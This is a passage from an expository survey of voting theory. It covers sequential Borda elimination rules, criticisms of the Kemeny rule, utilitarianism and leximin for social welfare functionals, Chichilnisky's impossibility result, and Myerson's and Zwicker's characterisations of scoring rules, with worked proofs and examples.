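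These rules return one ranking with possible ties, so the relevant form of reinforcement is the one for pairs, and none of them satisfies it. The two groups from the shortest proof that Condorcet rules violate reinforcement show why. Group one has two voters each for *acb*, *cba* and *bac*, so all Borda scores are equal and the alternatives tie. Group two has two *abc* voters and one *bac* voter, and produces the ranking *abc*. Under reinforcement, adding the completely tied group should not change this ranking. When the groups are combined, *c* is still eliminated first, but *b* then beats *a* by 5 to 4. The cycle in group one has no effect on the Borda scores while all three alternatives remain, but it includes a majority for *b* over *a* that matters once *c* is eliminated.

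Reinforcement still holds only for the alternatives eliminated first, and the theorem on Baldwin's rule assumes this property in full. Nanson's rule satisfies a weaker form, under which alternatives that both electorates remove first are also among the first removed by the combined electorate. The combined electorate may remove others as well, because an alternative's score can be far below average in one electorate, slightly above average in the other, and below average overall.

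Goto and Nakada combine the weaker form with neutrality, bottom IIA for whole tied groups, a requirement that a lone voter's favourite survive the first round, and an axiom about alternatives that tie with every other alternative. If such an alternative must always be eliminated in the first round, the axioms yield Nanson's rule. If it must survive unless all alternatives tie, adding an axiom about joint survivors yields the strict Nanson rule.

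Condorcet's principle follows from the assumptions by way of a simple test: an elimination rule based on Borda scores always ranks a Condorcet winner first if and only if it never removes an alternative with an above-average score. A Condorcet winner has positive margins against all remaining alternatives, so its score is above average in every round and such a rule never removes it. Conversely, a Condorcet winner could have any above-average score, so a rule that removed an alternative with such a score would sometimes remove a Condorcet winner. Among the rules that pass this test, Baldwin's removes the fewest alternatives per round and Nanson's removes the most.

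*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the Baldwin theorem that uses averaging over renamings instead of linear algebra. The proof assumes a stronger form of cancellation, which requires a complete tie whenever all Borda scores are equal, so it does not have to show that cycles have no effect on the first elimination.

Lederer criticises this line of work, calling full reinforcement for last places, which also appears in older characterisations of sequential rules, "technical and unconvincing". That seems harsh on at least one version of the idea. If two districts would each eliminate the same candidate first, that candidate has little reason to object to being eliminated first when the districts are combined. Anyone persuaded by the example of the two agreeing districts should find this somewhat persuasive too. The weaker form that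 Goto and Nakada use for Nanson's rule requires little more than this.

### The case against Kemeny

The oldest complaint about the Kemeny rule is that it is hard to compute. Finding a Kemeny ranking is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A computer can check all 720 possible rankings of six applicants, but twenty applicants have more than two quintillion. Sequential rules need only a few rounds of counting, though ties reduce this advantage. If every way of breaking ties is considered, deciding whether a given candidate can come first is generally NP-hard for these rules too, as Goto and Nakada report from the work of Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters. The difficulty of computing a Kemeny ranking hardly matters for a committee, but it may be decisive for a search engine that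 merges long lists.

The objection about proportionality depends on what the "voters" are. Ignoring 49% of the weight is absurd if they are weighted criteria, but if they are people who must live under one decision, majority rule has always done this. Averaging can also give odd results. Suppose that 60% report *abc* and 40% *cba*. These rankings disagree on all three pairs, and 60% of three rounds to two, so the Squared Kemeny rule selects the rankings that agree with the majority on two pairs, *acb* and *bac*. Under *bac*, the first place goes to an alternative that no voter ranks first. I would not want to defend that to the 60% in an election for a single post, but it may be a sensible compromise for a group planning the order in which to visit three restaurants.

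The most recent worry about the Kemeny rule is its stability. Lederer cites an example, from joint work with Eberl in 2026, in which a small change in the ballots almost reverses the Kemeny ranking. In a simple case, 51 voters report *abcde* and 50 report *edcba*. The rule returns *abcde*, but if one of the 51 switches to *edcba*, it returns *edcba*.

Instant runoff changes less. It puts *a* first and *e* second before the switch, and *e* first and *a* second after it. But it cannot order *b*, *c* and *d*, whom nobody ranks first, so both times it allows them in any order below the top two. The Squared Kemeny rule does not change at all, since 51 and 50 out of 101 both round to five pairs out of ten. Both times it returns the 22 rankings that agree with each camp on five pairs.

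## Continuity and neutrality when voters report utilities, 1977 to 1999

A ranking does not show how strongly a voter prefers *a* to *b*. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed using a number $u(x,i)$ that measures how good alternative *x* is for person *i*. A *social welfare functional* turns each table of such numbers into one ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties. For these functionals, IIA requires that the ranking of *x* and *y* depend only on the numbers for those two alternatives.

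Numbers alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem. One also has to decide which changes to the numbers leave the social ranking as it was. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compared several answers, including these:

- *Comparable gains:* nothing changes if we add a separate constant to each person's numbers and multiply everyone's by the same positive factor. We can then say that Ann gains more than Bob loses, but not that Ann is worse off than Bob.
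- *Comparable levels:* nothing changes if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. We can say that Ann is worse off, but not how gains compare with losses.
- *Full comparability:* nothing changes if we replace every $u$ by $a + bu$, with the same $a$ and the same positive $b$ for everyone. Both kinds of statement make sense.

If we may instead choose a different $a$ and $b$ for each person, the result is again dictatorship. Under IIA, only two numbers per person affect how society ranks *x* against *y*, and a suitable $a$ and $b$ turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. Only the order of each person's two numbers can therefore matter, so Arrow's theorem applies.

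### From independence to strong neutrality

Ordinary neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives rename them in the social ranking in the same way. *Strong neutrality* also applies to pairs of alternatives at different profiles. If every voter gives *x* and *y* the same utilities at one profile as *z* and *w* at another, society must rank *x* against *y* as it ranks *z* against *w*. Borda's rule satisfies ordinary neutrality but not strong neutrality, because the position of a third alternative can change the gap between the scores of *x* and *y*.

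Strong neutrality follows from IIA and *Pareto indifference*, the condition that two alternatives tie if each person gives the same number to both. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove this in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* for functionals defined for every table of numbers on three or more alternatives.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | anything |
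| Profile 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Profile 3 | anything | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |

*x* is also above *y* at profile 2, by IIA. *x* and *z* tie there by Pareto indifference, so *z* is above *y*. *z* is then above *y* at profile 3 by IIA, whatever the numbers for *x*. This replaces *x* with *z*. We can replace *y* in the same way, and three replacements swap *x* and *y*, since the pair (*x*, *y*) becomes (*z*, *y*), then (*z*, *x*), then (*y*, *x*).

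A single ranking of lists of numbers therefore determines the social ranking at every profile, a result called the *welfarism theorem*. The argument resembles field expansion in Arrow's proof, but it does not produce a dictator, because the lists still contain information about how much each person gains or loses.

Continuity can replace Pareto indifference here. For a social welfare functional, continuity means that if society ranks *x* at least as high as *y* at every profile in a convergent sequence, it also does so at the limit. Suppose every voter gives *x* and *y* the same utility, and raise each voter's utility for *x* by $1/k$. If society prefers whatever everybody prefers, it now ranks *x* above *y* for every $k$, so by continuity it ranks *x* at least as high as *y* at the original profile. The same argument with *x* and *y* exchanged shows that they tie.

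Without either axiom, names can still matter in ties, as they can in Arrow's setting when voters are indifferent.

### Why critics reject welfarism

Suppose a tax lowers a rich person's utility from 9 to 7 and raises a poor person's from 3 to 4. A burglary could have the same effects. Under strong neutrality, an observer who approves of the tax must also approve of the burglary.

Sen and several political philosophers have objected to judging alternatives by utility alone. D'Aspremont and Gevers also report the criticism that IIA makes the framework poorly suited to discussing rights. They reply that the numbers need not be utilities and could measure life expectancy, opportunities or anything else that matters for a person. An observer who cares about rights can therefore give a burglary victim a lower number than a taxpayer.

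This reply preserves the theorem, but whether the burglary is worse than the tax now depends on the numbers, and the axioms don't determine how to choose them. The reply is also awkward for a critic who thinks the burglary is wrong even though it is no worse for its victim than the tax would be.

### Utilitarianism and leximin

*Utilitarianism* ranks alternatives by the sum of everyone's utilities. *Leximin* prefers the alternative whose worst-off person has the higher utility, and if those two tie, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. If *x* gives two people utilities 1 and 9 and *y* gives them 2 and 3, utilitarianism selects *x* and leximin selects *y*.

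Both satisfy IIA, anonymity and the *strong Pareto principle*, which adds to Pareto indifference that *x* is better than *y* if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers separated the two by what one can compare. With comparable gains, these three axioms leave only utilitarianism. The proof needs no continuity. Take two lists with the same sum, such as (1, 5) and (4, 2):

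1. By anonymity, we can put each list in increasing order, which gives (1, 5) and (2, 4).
2. Since only gains matter, we can subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0).
3. Reordering gives (0, 1) twice, so the original lists tie.

For longer lists, we repeat the steps until nothing is left. If one list has a larger sum, we lower its numbers until the sums are equal, and the original list is then better by the strong Pareto principle.

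If utility levels can be compared between people but gains cannot, the result is leximin, provided two further conditions hold. The first excludes *leximax*, which starts from the best-off person. The second, *separability*, requires that the social ranking not depend on the utility levels of people who are indifferent among all the alternatives.

The choice between the two theories then seems to depend on what one can measure, which is an odd way to settle an ethical dispute. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought full comparability was the only natural assumption once one compares people at all, and they asked which rules satisfy the other axioms under it. Gevers and Deschamps took up the question in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978). In the 2002 survey's restatement of their theorem, only three kinds of rule remain when there are three or more people and anonymity holds: leximin, leximax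 and *weak* utilitarianism. Under weak utilitarianism, the alternative with the larger sum of utilities is better, but equal sums need not produce a tie.

Continuity excludes leximin, as Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, shows with an example for two people.

| *x* | *y* | Leximin | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/2) | (0, 1) | *x* | *y* |
| (1/1024, 1/2) | (0, 1) | *x* | *y* |
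| (0, 1/2) | (0, 1) | *y* | *y* |

Leximin selects *x* however little the first person gains from it. When that gain disappears, the worst-off people tie and the choice depends on the second person's utility, so the ranking jumps to *y*. Leximax violates continuity for a similar reason. Only utilitarianism is left, because continuity also removes the tie-breaks that weak utilitarianism allows, just as it removes the second list of points in Young's theorem.

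Maskin proved this result directly in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978). IIA, the strong Pareto principle and continuity together imply that society maximises some continuous function of the utilities. Separability makes this function a sum $g_1(u_1) + \dots + g_n(u_n)$, by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. Anonymity makes all the $g_i$ equal to a single function $g$, and the strong Pareto principle makes $g$ increasing.

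It remains to show that $g$ is a straight line. The following is a slight shortcut through Maskin's argument. We can set $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. Let $t$ be the level at which two people with $t$ each are as well off, socially, as one with 1 and one with 0, so that $g(t) = \tfrac12$. By full comparability, for any $a > b$, two people at $b + t(a-b)$ are then as good as one at $a$ and one at $b$. This gives

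$$g(t^2) = \tfrac14 \quad\text{and}\quad g(2t - t^2) = \tfrac34 .$$

Taking the same step between these two levels gives a level where $g$ is again $\tfrac12$, and this level must be $t$. So $3t^2 - 2t^3 = t$, and since $t$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $t = \tfrac12$. Two people at the midpoint are therefore always as good as one at each end, and a continuous function with this property is linear.

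The argument needs at least three people. With two, separability adds nothing to the strong Pareto principle, and a rule that counts the lower utility twice and the higher one once satisfies all the axioms.

Someone who accepts continuity but dislikes utilitarianism can give up another axiom. The rules below all satisfy IIA, Pareto indifference and anonymity, and the entries assume three or more people.

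| Rule | Strong Pareto | Separability | Continuity | Full comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lowest utility only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on lower ranks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of square roots (utilities not negative) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last rule gives priority to the badly off and is still continuous. It violates the invariance condition because adding the same amount to everybody's utility can change the ranking. Maskin concedes that this condition may be too strong, citing Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of utility below which misery dominates. If zero marks that level, adding 10 to every utility does more than change the scale.

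The 2002 survey justifies continuity on the grounds that measurement errors should have a limited effect on the social ranking. A defender of leximin can reply that the jump follows from the theory's central claim, that no benefit to the better-off justifies a loss to the worst-off. Continuity only settles ties in Young's theorem, but here it rules out that claim, so it is hard to treat as a technical assumption.

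Leximin violates continuity in Young's sense, because one badly off voter who joins a group can overturn its choice, however large the group is. Congar and Merlin's rule, which ranks alternatives by their worst place, also violates it.

### Separability and reinforcement

Separability is the part of reinforcement that still applies when the electorate is fixed. Voters who are indifferent among all the alternatives produce a complete tie on their own, so by reinforcement they do not affect the others' choice, whatever their level of utility.

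The converse fails. Macé gives a rule for two voters who grade candidates from 1 to 4. The rule is anonymous and separable, and it satisfies the strong Pareto principle. Among its verdicts are these:

| Grades of *x* | Grades of *y* | Better |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2, 2 | *y* |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | *y* |
| 2, 4 | 3, 3 | *y* |

If these were three separate electorates, reinforcement would require *y* to win among all six voters. But *x* and *y* receive the same grades from the six voters: one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4. An anonymous rule must declare a tie, so no extension of this rule to larger electorates can satisfy reinforcement.

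Such examples disappear when the scale is continuous. Macé shows that if grades can be any number from 0 to 1 and there are at least three voters, then anonymity, the strong Pareto principle, continuity and separability are enough to make the rule a sum of values $v(u_1) + \dots + v(u_n)$. The points are constructed using an unlimited supply of grades instead of the unlimited supply of voters that Young needed. The grade worth half as much as the top one is the grade $g$ for which two voters both giving $g$ ties with one giving 0 and the other giving 1. Repeating this between neighbouring grades gives the quarters, then the eighths, and continuity determines the values of all the other grades.

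### When the grades themselves should be added

*Range voting* elects the candidate with the highest sum of grades between 0 and 1. Maskin's invariance condition doesn't suit it, because adding a constant to a grade may lead outside the scale. Macé uses two conditions that stay inside:

- *Contraction:* if two lists of grades tie, they still tie when we multiply every grade by the same factor between 0 and 1.
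- *Symmetry:* if two lists tie, they still tie when we replace every grade $u$ by $1-u$. A grade of 0.7 for a candidate counts like a grade of 0.3 against.

They leave only range voting when added to the four axioms above. Let $v(0) = 0$ and $v(1) = 1$, and let $z$ be the grade for which $(z, z)$ ties with $(u, 1-u)$. By symmetry $(1-z, 1-z)$ ties with $(1-u, u)$, which is the same list in another order, so $z = \tfrac12$. Hence $v(u) + v(1-u) = 2v(\tfrac12)$ for every $u$, and setting $u = 0$ gives $v(\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$. Since $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ ties with $(0, 1)$, contraction by one half makes $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ tie with $(0, \tfrac12)$, so $v(\tfrac14) = \tfrac14$. By symmetry $v(\tfrac34) = \tfrac34$. The same steps then give the values at the eighths, and so on.

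Neither condition is redundant. Adding the *squares* of the grades satisfies contraction but not symmetry, and a suitable S-shaped $v$ satisfies symmetry but not contraction. Pivato had already characterised range voting with a variable electorate, but only up to the choice of $v$.

Macé assumes that voters grade sincerely. With two candidates, a voter who wants to influence the result should give one of them 1 and the other 0, which makes range voting work like approval voting. But many voters in an experiment during the 2012 French presidential election used intermediate grades.

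### Relative utilitarianism

Everyone uses the same scale on a ballot. An observer who knows only people's preferences must construct one, and can do so partly from their preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ann maximises expected utility and is indifferent between *b* for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of *a* and a 40% chance of *c*. Then *b* lies 60% of the way from *c* to *a* on her scale. Her preferences over lotteries determine her utilities except for the zero point and the unit.

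*Relative utilitarianism* fixes both by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adding them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their main change was to remove from IIA the requirement that society ignore how strong people's preferences are.

IIA in its full form must be dropped, because other alternatives now set each voter's scale. Suppose *a* gives Ann 4 and Bob 0, and *b* gives Ann 0 and Bob 4. If *c* gives Ann 0 and Bob 8, rescaling halves Bob's utilities relative to Ann's, and *a* beats *b* by 1 to ½. If *c* instead gives Ann 8 and Bob 0, *b* beats *a*. As with Borda's rule, an alternative that need not win can reverse the order of two others.

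Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, used an axiom closer to reinforcement, *extended Pareto*. Divide society into any two groups. The axiom requires that each group have a collective preference, depending only on its members, such that

- if both groups find lottery *p* at least as good as *q*, so does society, and
- if one of them also strictly prefers *p*, so does society.

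A group's preference turns out to be society's preference when everyone outside the group is completely indifferent. This is therefore the pairwise form of reinforcement for a fixed population, in which voters outside the group are completely indifferent instead of absent.

*Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon 1995), the earlier version of the article, derives the rule in steps. The ordinary Pareto principle implies that society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, which is a multi-profile form of a theorem by John Harsanyi. At this point one person's weight may still depend on another's preferences. Extended Pareto makes each person's weight depend only on their own preferences, and anonymity makes the formula the same for everyone.

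One could still scale utilities by their standard deviation across the alternatives instead of their range. Dhillon excludes this with a weak form of IIA, which requires that adding alternatives makes no difference if everybody finds them equivalent to some lottery over the existing ones. A copy of an existing alternative meets this condition, and adding it can change the standard deviation but not the range.

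Börgers and Choo (2017) published a counterexample to this derivation in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, so the derivation is not reliable as it stands. As the 2002 survey presents it, Dhillon and Mertens's theorem replaces extended Pareto with a continuity axiom and a condition on a person who is indifferent between *x* and *y*. If society finds *x* at least as good as *y* when that person is indifferent among all alternatives, it must still do so when the person has preferences about other alternatives. Dhillon had hoped to avoid the continuity axiom, which "has no clear ethical interpretation".

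Relative utilitarianism treats two people with the same preferences alike, whatever units the observer starts with. It also gives someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream as much weight as someone choosing between life and death, which is a strange way to measure welfare, though a reasonable way to share influence in a vote.

### Continuity in the topological sense

In 1980 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky used "continuity" for a different property, that a small change in people's preferences must cause only a small change in the social preference. She showed that this can be incompatible with anonymity and *unanimity*, the condition that if everyone has the same preference, society has it too.

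The simplest case involves two goods, such as parks and roads. Suppose each person wants to move as far as possible in some direction, such as "more parks and slightly fewer roads". Each preference is then a point on a circle, and so is the outcome. An obvious rule for two people takes the direction halfway between theirs along the shorter arc. If one person's preference is at 0° and the other's is at 179°, the outcome is 89.5°. If the second preference shifts to 181°, the shorter arc is on the other side and the outcome jumps to 270.5°.

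No cleverer rule avoids the jump. Suppose a rule is continuous. Keep the second person still and let the first go once around the circle. The outcome returns to where it started, so it has gone around a whole number of times, $k$, which may be zero or negative. By anonymity, $k$ is the same if the second person goes around instead. Now compare two journeys with the same start and end:

- *One after the other:* the first person goes around, then the second. The outcome goes around $2k$ times.
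- *Together:* both go around side by side. By unanimity the outcome goes with them, so it goes around once.

Gradually reducing the first person's head start changes one journey into the other. The number of turns cannot jump along the way, so $2k = 1$, which is impossible because $k$ must be a whole number. With $n$ people, the equation is $nk = 1$.

The hole in the middle of the circle causes the problem. If everyone's direction lies between 0° and 90°, averaging the angles is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved in 1983 that, for a large class of connected preference spaces, such a rule exists for every number of voters exactly when the space is *contractible*. A space is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. An arc or a disc is contractible, but a circle is not. Contractibility, like Black's condition for majority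 voting, restricts the preferences that people may have.

This matters only to the extent that a rule ought to be continuous in this sense, and the case for that is weak. A voting rule that chooses among finitely many candidates must switch from one winner to another somewhere, unless it always chooses the same one. Plurality is continuous in Young's sense because that axiom allows ties where the winner changes. The halfway rule could likewise return both 90° and 270° when two people are exactly opposed, but Chichilnisky's theorem excludes this because it requires a single outcome.

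It also excludes total indifference. If society and its members may be indifferent, the set of preferences becomes a disc, with indifference at the centre, and averaging people's directions as vectors gives a continuous rule. Two people with opposite preferences then produce social indifference, which seems right.

Measurement error is some reason to want small changes in preferences to have small effects on the outcome, but which changes count as small depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. When ballots are rankings from a finite set, any two different ballots are at least one swap apart. Every rule is then continuous, so the axiom excludes nothing, even though the voters and their conflicts are the same.

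## Scoring rules with fewer assumptions: Myerson, Zwicker and Pivato, 1995 to 2013

Smith and Young proved their theorems for ballots that rank the alternatives. In 1995 the economist Roger Myerson showed that reinforcement, continuity and neutrality still allow only rules that add up points when voters choose from any finite list of possible ballots. William Zwicker and Marcus Pivato later worked out what remains without neutrality or without continuity.

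### Ballots that are not rankings

Young's theorem does not cover approval voting, because a voter's ranking does not determine which alternatives the voter approves. In Myerson's example, two voters prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The first assigns them utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, and the second 1, 0.9 and 0. Both approve *a* and must decide whether to approve *b* too. Approving *b* helps if *b* and *c* are in a close race and hurts if *a* and *b* are. If all close races are equally likely, the first voter approves only *a*, because approving *b* could gain 0.1 or lose 0.9. The second voter could gain 0.9 or lose 0.1, and so approves both.

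Myerson therefore assumes nothing about the set of possible ballots except that it is finite. A ballot may be a ranking, a set of names or a coloured card. A profile $R$ records the number $R(v)$ of voters who cast each ballot $v$. In a scoring rule, ballot $v$ gives $S_x(v)$ points to alternative $x$, and the winners are the alternatives with the highest total

$$\sum_v R(v)\, S_x(v).$$

Under this definition, plurality, approval voting and Borda's rule differ only in which lists of points a voter may submit. The definition also covers ballots that are partial orders. One of Endriss and Fioravanti's example rules gives an alternative one point for each alternative the voter ranks below it.

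Reinforcement and continuity need no rewording, since they refer only to numbers of ballots and sets of winners. Neutrality must be reworded because a coloured card has no names on it to exchange. Myerson requires that, for every renaming of the alternatives, some exchange of ballot types renames the winners in the same way. For example, swapping red and blue cards might swap *a* and *b* among the winners.

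The theorem is that every rule with these three properties is a scoring rule.

### What a bloc of voters can count on

Myerson also gives a reason to accept reinforcement that does not depend on merging districts. Suppose a bloc of voters plans its votes together without knowing how everyone else will vote, and is considering switching from one plan to another. *Nonreversal* requires that if the switch can change the winner from *x* to *y* when the others vote one way, it cannot change the winner from *y* to *x* when they vote another way.

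Reinforcement implies nonreversal. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the bloc's votes under the two plans, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two possibilities for everyone else's votes. Suppose the switch from $P$ to $Q$ replaces *x* with *y* when the others vote $R_1$, and *y* with *x* when they vote $R_2$. Then *x* wins at both $P + R_1$ and $Q + R_2$, and *y* wins at both $Q + R_1$ and $P + R_2$. Each pair adds up to the same electorate, $P + Q + R_1 + R_2$. By reinforcement, the winners in this electorate are the common winners of the first pair and also the common winners of the second. So *x* and *y* both win in all four cases, which contradicts the assumption that the switch replaced one with the other.

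The converse holds too, provided that all alternatives tie when nobody votes. The earlier instant-runoff example, in which *a* wins the North and the South but *b* wins the union, shows the connection. If the thirteen southern voters are the only other voters, the northern bloc changes the winner from *a* to *b* by turning out. If nobody else votes, the bloc turns a complete tie into a win for *a*. Northern organisers who care only whether *a* or *b* wins therefore need to know what the South is doing before they can tell whether turning out helps *a*.

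Even with nonreversal, voters may have to guess. Under plurality, for example, a supporter of a minor candidate has to guess which two candidates are in contention. But once the voter has picked a pair, a change of ballot works in the same direction whatever the other voters do.

### The proof

Young's proof relied on the places in a ranking. Myerson does not assume that ballots are rankings, so he first finds a separate test for each pair of alternatives and then shows that the tests are consistent with one another.

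*Step 1. Every set of alternatives can tie.* Assume that the rule does not always make all alternatives tie, and let $L$ be a smallest set of winners that occurs. Suppose $L$ contained two alternatives *x* and *y*. Some alternative *z* is outside $L$, and exchanging *x* and *z* produces a profile that elects $L$ with *z* in place of *x*. Both sets contain *y*, so by reinforcement the combined electorate elects their intersection, which is $L$ without *x*. This contradicts the choice of $L$ as a smallest set. So $L$ has only one member, and by neutrality every alternative can win alone.

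As in Young's proof, adding up renamings then gives, for each alternative *x*, a profile $R_x$ at which *x* wins alone and its rivals are interchangeable. With three alternatives, *a* and *b* are the only winners at $R_a + R_b$. If *c* won there, adding $R_c$ would make *c* the only winner at $R_a + R_b + R_c$. By symmetry, *b* would also win at $R_a + R_c$, and adding $R_b$ would make *b* the only winner at that same combined profile, which is a contradiction. Myerson extends the argument to sets of any size, and arranges that each of these profiles contains every possible ballot at least once.

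*Step 2. Each pair has a balance.* By reinforcement, *a* is the only winner at any sum of profiles where *a* wins alone, and the same is true of *b*. A sum of profiles of the first kind therefore can't equal a sum of profiles of the second, so a hyperplane separates the two kinds. Its coefficients give each ballot $v$ a number $w_{ab}(v)$, and the *balance* of *a* against *b* at a profile is the sum of these numbers over the ballots in it. The balance of *b* against *a* is its negative. The balance of *a* against *b* is never lower at a profile where *a* wins alone than at one where *b* wins alone.

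Continuity turns this into an exact test: *a* wins if and only if its balance against every rival is zero or more.

- Suppose *a* wins alone at $R$. If we add a profile where *b* wins alone to $n$ copies of $R$, *a* still wins alone for large $n$. The copies therefore cannot have lowered the balance, so it is at least zero at $R$. If *a* only ties at $R$, adding a profile where *a* wins alone to the copies leads to the same conclusion.
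- Conversely, suppose all of *a*'s balances at $R$ are zero or more. Add to $n$ copies of $R$ a fixed profile where they are all positive. Every rival now has a negative balance against *a* and cannot win, so *a* wins alone for every $n$. By continuity *a* is among the winners at $R$.

*Step 3. The balances come from points.* Under a scoring rule, the balance of *a* against *b* is the difference between their totals, so three balances can never form a circle, with *a* ahead of *b*, *b* ahead of *c* and *c* ahead of *a*. To show that the balances here cannot form one either, suppose that some collection of ballots, possibly with negative numbers, produces such a circle. Take a profile from step 1 at which exactly *a*, *b* and *c* tie, and add the collection to many copies of that profile. By continuity, only *a*, *b* and *c* can win. But each of them is now behind another, so nobody wins,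 which is impossible.

The inequalities for the three balances therefore have no common solution. By the duality theorem of linear programming, a system like this is unsolvable only if some weighted sum of its members cancels out. So there are weights $p, q, r \geq 0$, not all zero, with

$$p\, w_{ab}(v) + q\, w_{bc}(v) + r\, w_{ca}(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every ballot } v.$$

All three weights are positive. At a profile where *a* and *b* tie ahead of *c*, the first balance is zero, the second is positive and the third is negative, so $q$ and $r$ are either both zero or both positive. The same holds for the other pairs of weights. Multiplying a balance by a positive number does not change who is ahead, so we can replace each balance with its product with its weight. The new balances add up like differences between totals.

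With more alternatives, all the balances need a common unit. Myerson picks one alternative *h* and takes a profile at which all the others tie with each other and beat *h*. He then rescales each balance against *h* so that the lead over *h* at this profile is 1. The rescaled balance of *x* against *h* gives the points for *x*, and *h* gets no points.

The argument uses neutrality only in step 1, to guarantee the ties. The need for ties also explains why the argument does not settle the 2009 conjecture about rules that return rankings. Under the Kemeny rule, some sets of rankings can never be the exact set of winners. For example, the scores of *abc* and *cba* always sum to zero, so if both are highest, both are zero and all six rankings win.

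### Three colours of card

Myerson gives an example of what can happen without these ties. There are four alternatives, and each voter hands in a red, yellow or blue card. The table gives each card's contribution to the balances.

| Balance | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| *b* against *c* | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| *c* against *a* | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| *d* against *a* | −1 | −9 | 23 |
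| *d* against *b* | 23 | −1 | −9 |
| *d* against *c* | −9 | 23 | −1 |

With one card of each colour, *a* leads *b*, *b* leads *c* and *c* leads *a*, each by 1. But *d* leads all three by 13, so *d* wins. Whenever *a*, *b* and *c* form such a cycle, *d* is ahead of them, so there is always a winner. The rule satisfies reinforcement and continuity, and every alternative can win alone.

Yet no list of points reproduces this rule. It elects both *a* and *b* at some profiles, all of which have exactly twice as many blue cards as red. Under a scoring rule, *a* and *b* would have equal totals at these profiles, so the difference between their totals would be a positive multiple of the first row. Likewise, the differences between *b* and *c* and between *c* and *a* would be positive multiples of the next two rows. With one card of each colour, *a* would then have more points than *b*, *b* more than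 *c*, and *c* more than *a*, which is impossible.

The circle affects voters even where *d* is out of contention. Suppose nine people arrive together, with three cards of each colour.

| Red, yellow and blue cards before | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 100 | *c* | *b* |
| 0, 100, 1 | *b* | *a* |
| 100, 1, 0 | *a* | *c* |

The nine voters never reverse the order of the same two alternatives, so nonreversal holds. But adding them favours *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, so it is hard to say what they want. Myerson proposed a stronger axiom that excludes such cycles, but left open whether it could always replace neutrality in the theorem.

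Scoring rules do not have to be neutral. A two-thirds rule for changing the constitution is a scoring rule that gives 2 points for a vote to keep the constitution and 1 for a vote to amend it, except in how it treats an exact tie. The other example, the count with weights of 1, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$ from the first section, lacks the ties that step 1 provides. Since $\sqrt2$ is irrational, *a* and *b* cannot tie once anyone has voted for either. A complete theory of scoring rules without neutrality would have to cover this count and exclude the coloured cards.

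### Letting the average vote decide

Neutrality makes no sense in some decisions. For example, a teacher who turns test scores into a letter grade does not want A and F to be interchangeable. Zwicker (2008), in *Consistency without neutrality in voting rules*, studied scoring rules for any kind of ballot and outcome, in which a table lists how many points each ballot gives each outcome. The Kemeny rule, approval voting and some grading systems belong to this class.

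Zwicker proved that these are exactly the *mean proximity rules*. Such a rule represents each possible ballot and each possible outcome as a point in space, finds the average position of the ballots cast, and selects the nearest outcome. For course grades, the space is a line, and the rule selects the grade nearest the average test score.

One direction of the proof, which Lahaie and Shah, in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*, present as the key step, rests on a property of averages. If $n$ ballots lie at points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\mu$, then for any point $z$

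$$\sum_i |x_i - z|^2 = n\,|\mu - z|^2 + \sum_i |x_i - \mu|^2.$$

The last sum does not depend on $z$, so the outcome nearest to the average has the smallest total squared distance to the ballots. We can therefore let each ballot give an outcome points equal to minus the squared distance between them.

A scoring rule can be restated in terms of distance by giving each type of ballot its own axis and placing the ballot one unit along it. Each outcome's coordinates are the scores it gets from the different types of ballot. An extra coordinate, which is zero for the ballots, can put all outcomes at the same distance from the origin. The outcome nearest to the average ballot is then the one with the highest total score.

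The six rankings of three alternatives form a regular hexagon under Borda's rule and six corners of a cube under the Kemeny rule. The cube's three coordinates are 1 or −1 according to whether the voter prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so *abc* is at $(1, 1, -1)$. The other two corners, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$, represent the two cycles.

The nine voters from the section on the Kemeny rule have margins of 3, 5 and 1 on these comparisons, so their average is at $(\tfrac39, \tfrac59, \tfrac19)$. The nearest corner is the cycle $(1,1,1)$, and the nearest ranking is *abc*, which the Kemeny rule selects. Borda's rule differs only in ignoring position along the diagonal between the two cycles. If we look at the cube along that diagonal, the six rankings form Borda's hexagon, and the average appears on the border between *abc* and *bac*, which tie under Borda's rule.

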